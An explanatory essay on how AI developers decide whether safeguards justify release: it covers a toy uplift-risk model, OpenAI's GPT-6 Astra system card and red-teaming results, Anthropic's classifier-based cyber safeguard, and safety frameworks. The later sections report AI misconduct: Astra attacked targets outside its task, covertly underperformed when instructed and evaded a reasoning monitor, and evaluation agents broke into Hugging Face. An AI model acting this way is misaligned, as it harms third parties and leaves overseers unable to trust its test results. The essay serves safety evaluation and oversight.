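risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

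Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice using the assistant without safeguards makes Q requests per week, so r requests take r/Q weeks. With safeguards on, the same requests take an extra E(r) weeks because the novice has to evade the safeguards. A novice who spends four of twelve weeks on evasion therefore gets only as far as they would in eight weeks without safeguards.

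The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant uses the curve for the unsafeguarded assistant instead of the curve for no assistant, which is almost certainly a misprint.

### An invented example

Suppose 100 novices attempt an attack each year, and each gives up after 12 weeks. Every number in this table is invented.

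| Situation | Weeks of useful work | Chance of success | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 | 1% | 1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 12 | 4% | 4 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 8 | 2% | 2 |

Without safeguards, the assistant raises novices' chance of success by three percentage points. With safeguards, novices spend a third of their time evading them, and the assistant raises their chance by only one point. The developer can release the assistant if its threshold is two extra successes per year, but not if it is half an extra success.

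The safeguards use up only a third of the time but remove two-thirds of the uplift, because the example assumes that most of the progress comes late. Eight weeks of work therefore gives only half the chance of success that twelve weeks does. If the chance rose in a straight line instead, eight weeks would give about 2.7%, and the safeguards would remove less than half of the uplift, even though the red team's results would be identical.

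### How far could the guesses move the answer?

The evasion time is the only input that comes directly from the red team. Experts estimate how well novices would do with an unsafeguarded assistant, partly by using capability tests. They also have to judge the number of attempts, the damage, people's persistence and the chance of success with no assistant. In the safety case, Clymer and colleagues cite "expert assessment" as the evidence for several other claims, including that the red team's requests resemble those a real attacker would make.

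These judgments can easily affect the risk estimate more than the measurement does. In the invented example, suppose experts think there could be 30 to 300 attempts per year, and that a novice with no assistant has a 0.5% to 1.5% chance of success. The uplift from the safeguarded assistant is then between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which gives between 0.15 and 4.5 extra successes per year. The estimate varies 30-fold with the same red-team result, and the range includes both of the thresholds above.

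The uplift also depends on how long novices persist. If they were willing to work for 18 weeks and still lost a third of their time, they would have 12 useful weeks and a 4% chance of success. If they had a 2% chance after 18 weeks with no assistant, the uplift would be two percentage points instead of one.

Better trials would narrow these ranges, but only slowly, as the wide margin of error in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial shows.

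The formula can also give a negative uplift for very strong safeguards. Suppose evasion used up eight of the twelve weeks, and four weeks of useful work gave a 0.5% chance of success. The uplift would be −0.5 points, as if releasing the assistant prevented attacks. This could happen only if novices kept trying to evade the safeguards when they would do better without the assistant. A cautious developer should assume that many would stop using it, and count any negative uplift as zero.

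Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. To use one, the developer at least has to write down its guesses, so a critic can change one and see whether the decision changes. The developer could also make every guess pessimistic, but Clymer and colleagues warn that this can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The output is best used to find out which assumptions the release depends on, and a developer shouldn't release an AI model just because the final number is slightly below T.

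### How quickly the developer has to react

The example safety case also covers what happens after release. The developer keeps paying people to attack the safeguards, giving them months to do it and money to buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month reaction time arbitrarily, then checked it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Novices partway through an attempt start to progress faster, and the risk rises. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass T, so a developer who reacts within one month is in time.

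This works only for attacks that take a long time to prepare, and the researchers leave faster attacks as an open problem. Cyberattacks can be much faster. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours, with experts supervising but giving it no ideas. A month would be far too long to leave a universal jailbreak for that capability unfixed.

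The example also considers only novices. OpenAI has to consider well-resourced attackers too, and the possibility that Astra takes a harmful cyber action nobody asked for. A safety case for Astra would need a separate argument for each of these.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

In its release process for Astra, OpenAI first rated the model's capabilities, which determined how strong the safeguards had to be. It then decided whether the safeguards were strong enough.

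For the High level in biology, OpenAI compared Astra's scores on four tests with thresholds based on expert performance. It reported each score twice, once as measured and once with refusals counted as correct.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
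| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds after the adjustment, and OpenAI treated it as High. The adjustment changed the outcome only for the test of hands-on knowledge. That test has 60 questions, so Astra apparently got about 38 right and refused about 16. Counting all the refusals as correct is generous, but Astra also exceeded the threshold on the questions it answered, getting about 86% of them right. OpenAI considers the third and fourth tests close to saturated and may retire them.

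The next level up is Critical, which in biology means that a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human intervention. For this level, OpenAI also reported results for a helpful-only version. Astra stayed below the thresholds on all four current tests. But OpenAI acknowledges that most of these thresholds were difficult to set and calls them preliminary. For three of the tests, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The capability rating therefore depends on expert judgment as well as measured scores.

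The evidence on cybersecurity was mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into a widely used browser and the operating system. Astra took 29 hours to produce the first browser exploit, which worked on a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI rated the model Critical, the cautious reading of this evidence.

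### Were Astra's safeguards good enough?

OpenAI published several results with different safeguards in place. The clearest comparison is between the standard safeguards and Daybreak Blue, an access program for verified cyber defenders. In a test of building proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. In a test of simulated attacks on a defender's own systems, it completed 7.4% under the standard safeguards and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue.

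Both versions of each test used the same model, so the standard safeguards clearly withhold most of this capability from people who ask for it directly. The results don't show how well the safeguards resist a jailbreak. The safeguards also have a drawback, which is that Astra would be nearly useless for this kind of work to defenders outside the program. Daybreak Blue retains some safeguards, so it isn't a pre-mitigation version, and with it Astra completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

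SecureBio tested two versions of Astra on biology, one helpful-only and one with safeguards. The version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the BioTIER requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it blocked more than four times as many harmless requests.

The result looks worse than OpenAI's own. OpenAI's test of severe biology requests gave Astra's responses a safety score of 0.998 out of 1, even without the outer filters. The two organizations probably have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and SecureBio has noted that a model's answers to requests it should refuse can vary a lot in risk. Still, a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would think that Astra gave almost no unsafe answers.

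In OpenAI's tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks for severe biology requests, Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. OpenAI explains that attacker programs wrote these prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models' low scores partly result from how the set was made. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI hadn't used in training, which is a good precaution, but a separate score for that half would be more informative than the average.

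There were two further searches for new jailbreaks. OpenAI's automated search used at least 200,000 processor-hours and found some jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then worked to block them. Four private red-teaming organizations found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. Those criteria cover how many forbidden requests a jailbreak unlocks and how much it reduces the model's ability, which OpenAI measures with a cyber capability benchmark. The outside teams could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, so their failure is better evidence that the safeguards work than ordinary users' failure would be. However, OpenAI doesn't report the teams' hours or budgets.

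OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report. The public summary of that report in the system card doesn't identify any red-team result that would have blocked the launch. The AI Security Institute's procedure differs mainly in that it starts with a requirement that the safeguards can fail to meet.

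A bad result may just lead OpenAI to make repairs. After SecureBio found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI replaced that variant and went ahead with the launch. That is a reasonable response to a fault the developer can fix. Repairs would be less reassuring if testers kept finding new universal jailbreaks after each one, and a developer should decide in advance how many rounds of testing and repair it would accept.

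### What the testers could see

Outside testers had limited time and access to Astra, most clearly when testing whether it misbehaves on its own initiative. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research had three days and could access the model's written reasoning for only two of them. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The AI Security Institute ran out of time for some of its planned tests of whether people can monitor Astra. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing.

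The institute also tested how often Astra attacks targets outside its assigned task. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version completed an unrequested attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that if Astra attacked only when it correctly reasoned that the targets were simulated, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. A tester would need to repeat the runs with the classifiers on to find out whether the public product would have stopped these attacks.

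Testing a model without safeguards can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Evaluators who switch those safeguards off need another way to contain the test.

Astra can hide that it is failing questions on purpose, which is another problem for the release decision. When OpenAI told it to do badly on WMDP, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate failures. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed on purpose.

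Astra did this only on instruction, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it underperformed in its real capability tests. But a safety case has to include evidence that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could rely partly on the claim that models seemed unable to fake good behavior well enough to pass safety tests. Developers now need stronger evidence for that claim.

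### A closer call at Anthropic

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5 shows how much can depend on judgment near a threshold. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treats Mythos as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

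In cybersecurity, comparing the two products is almost a before-and-after test of the safeguard. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an older model, Opus 4.8, on tests such as exploit development. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the cyber tasks and passed them to that model. The safeguard therefore lowers cyber capability to that of a model Anthropic had already released, which is a clearer standard than a percentage of blocked requests. The safeguard works only when the classifiers recognize the task, so someone with a working jailbreak could still get Fable's full ability. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released, which makes such a failure more serious.

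### What companies have committed to

In a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company commits to thresholds, tests and responses before it has a particular model to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

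The reviewers looked for pairs of thresholds. One describes a level of danger, and the other describes how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches it. If the safeguards fall short, the company should pause. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most did not commit to major steps such as a pause, using phrases like "may consider," and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

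The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, led the earlier proposal on which they based the criteria. They acknowledge that AI risk management is much younger than the industries they compare it with. They scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But a company that matched the highest-scoring of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, so most of the companies could improve a lot by adopting what other frameworks already contain.

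Laws now refer to these frameworks. California requires large developers to publish one that also covers models they use internally, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

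If a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A commitment to "appropriate" safeguards, for example, is much harder to violate than a commitment not to launch if outside testers find a universal jailbreak within a stated number of hours. Regulators therefore need to set minimum requirements for what a company's framework contains, as well as penalties for ignoring it.

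### How much should developers publish?

Supporters of disclosure argue that outsiders can't check a release decision without the evidence behind it. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to publish results from tests run with and without safeguards. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company publishes something specific, such as a detailed threshold, its competitors find it harder to claim that doing so is impractical. Customers and investors can also use the information to judge the risks they take on.

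The main argument against disclosure is that attackers can read the same documents. OpenAI left details from its internal safeguards report out of the system card because they might help attackers. It also withheld its biological attack scenarios and the names of the products Astra broke into, since some systems might still have the flaws. These are good reasons. For example, a description of exactly what triggers a ban would help people avoid one.

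Publishing details about safeguards can also make a completed test less reliable. Clymer and colleagues point out that if a developer plans to publish such details after launch, the red team needs the same information during the test. Otherwise, real attackers will know more than the testers did.

Publishing overall results carries much less risk. An attacker might learn from the scores which company has the weakest safeguards, but they could also find that out easily by trying to get past them, as FAR.AI's tests showed. The number of hours a red team spent, the access it had, and the share of harmless requests that a filter blocked are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

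The AI Security Institute suggests giving selected outsiders a full justification and the public a redacted one, which is a sensible compromise. OpenAI already does part of this by showing its biological attack scenarios to trusted third parties. This would be more convincing if someone other than the developer chose the outsiders. The public version should also include the result that would have stopped the release. A developer could publish a rule such as "no launch if experts find a universal jailbreak in under 200 hours" without revealing how any of its safeguards work.
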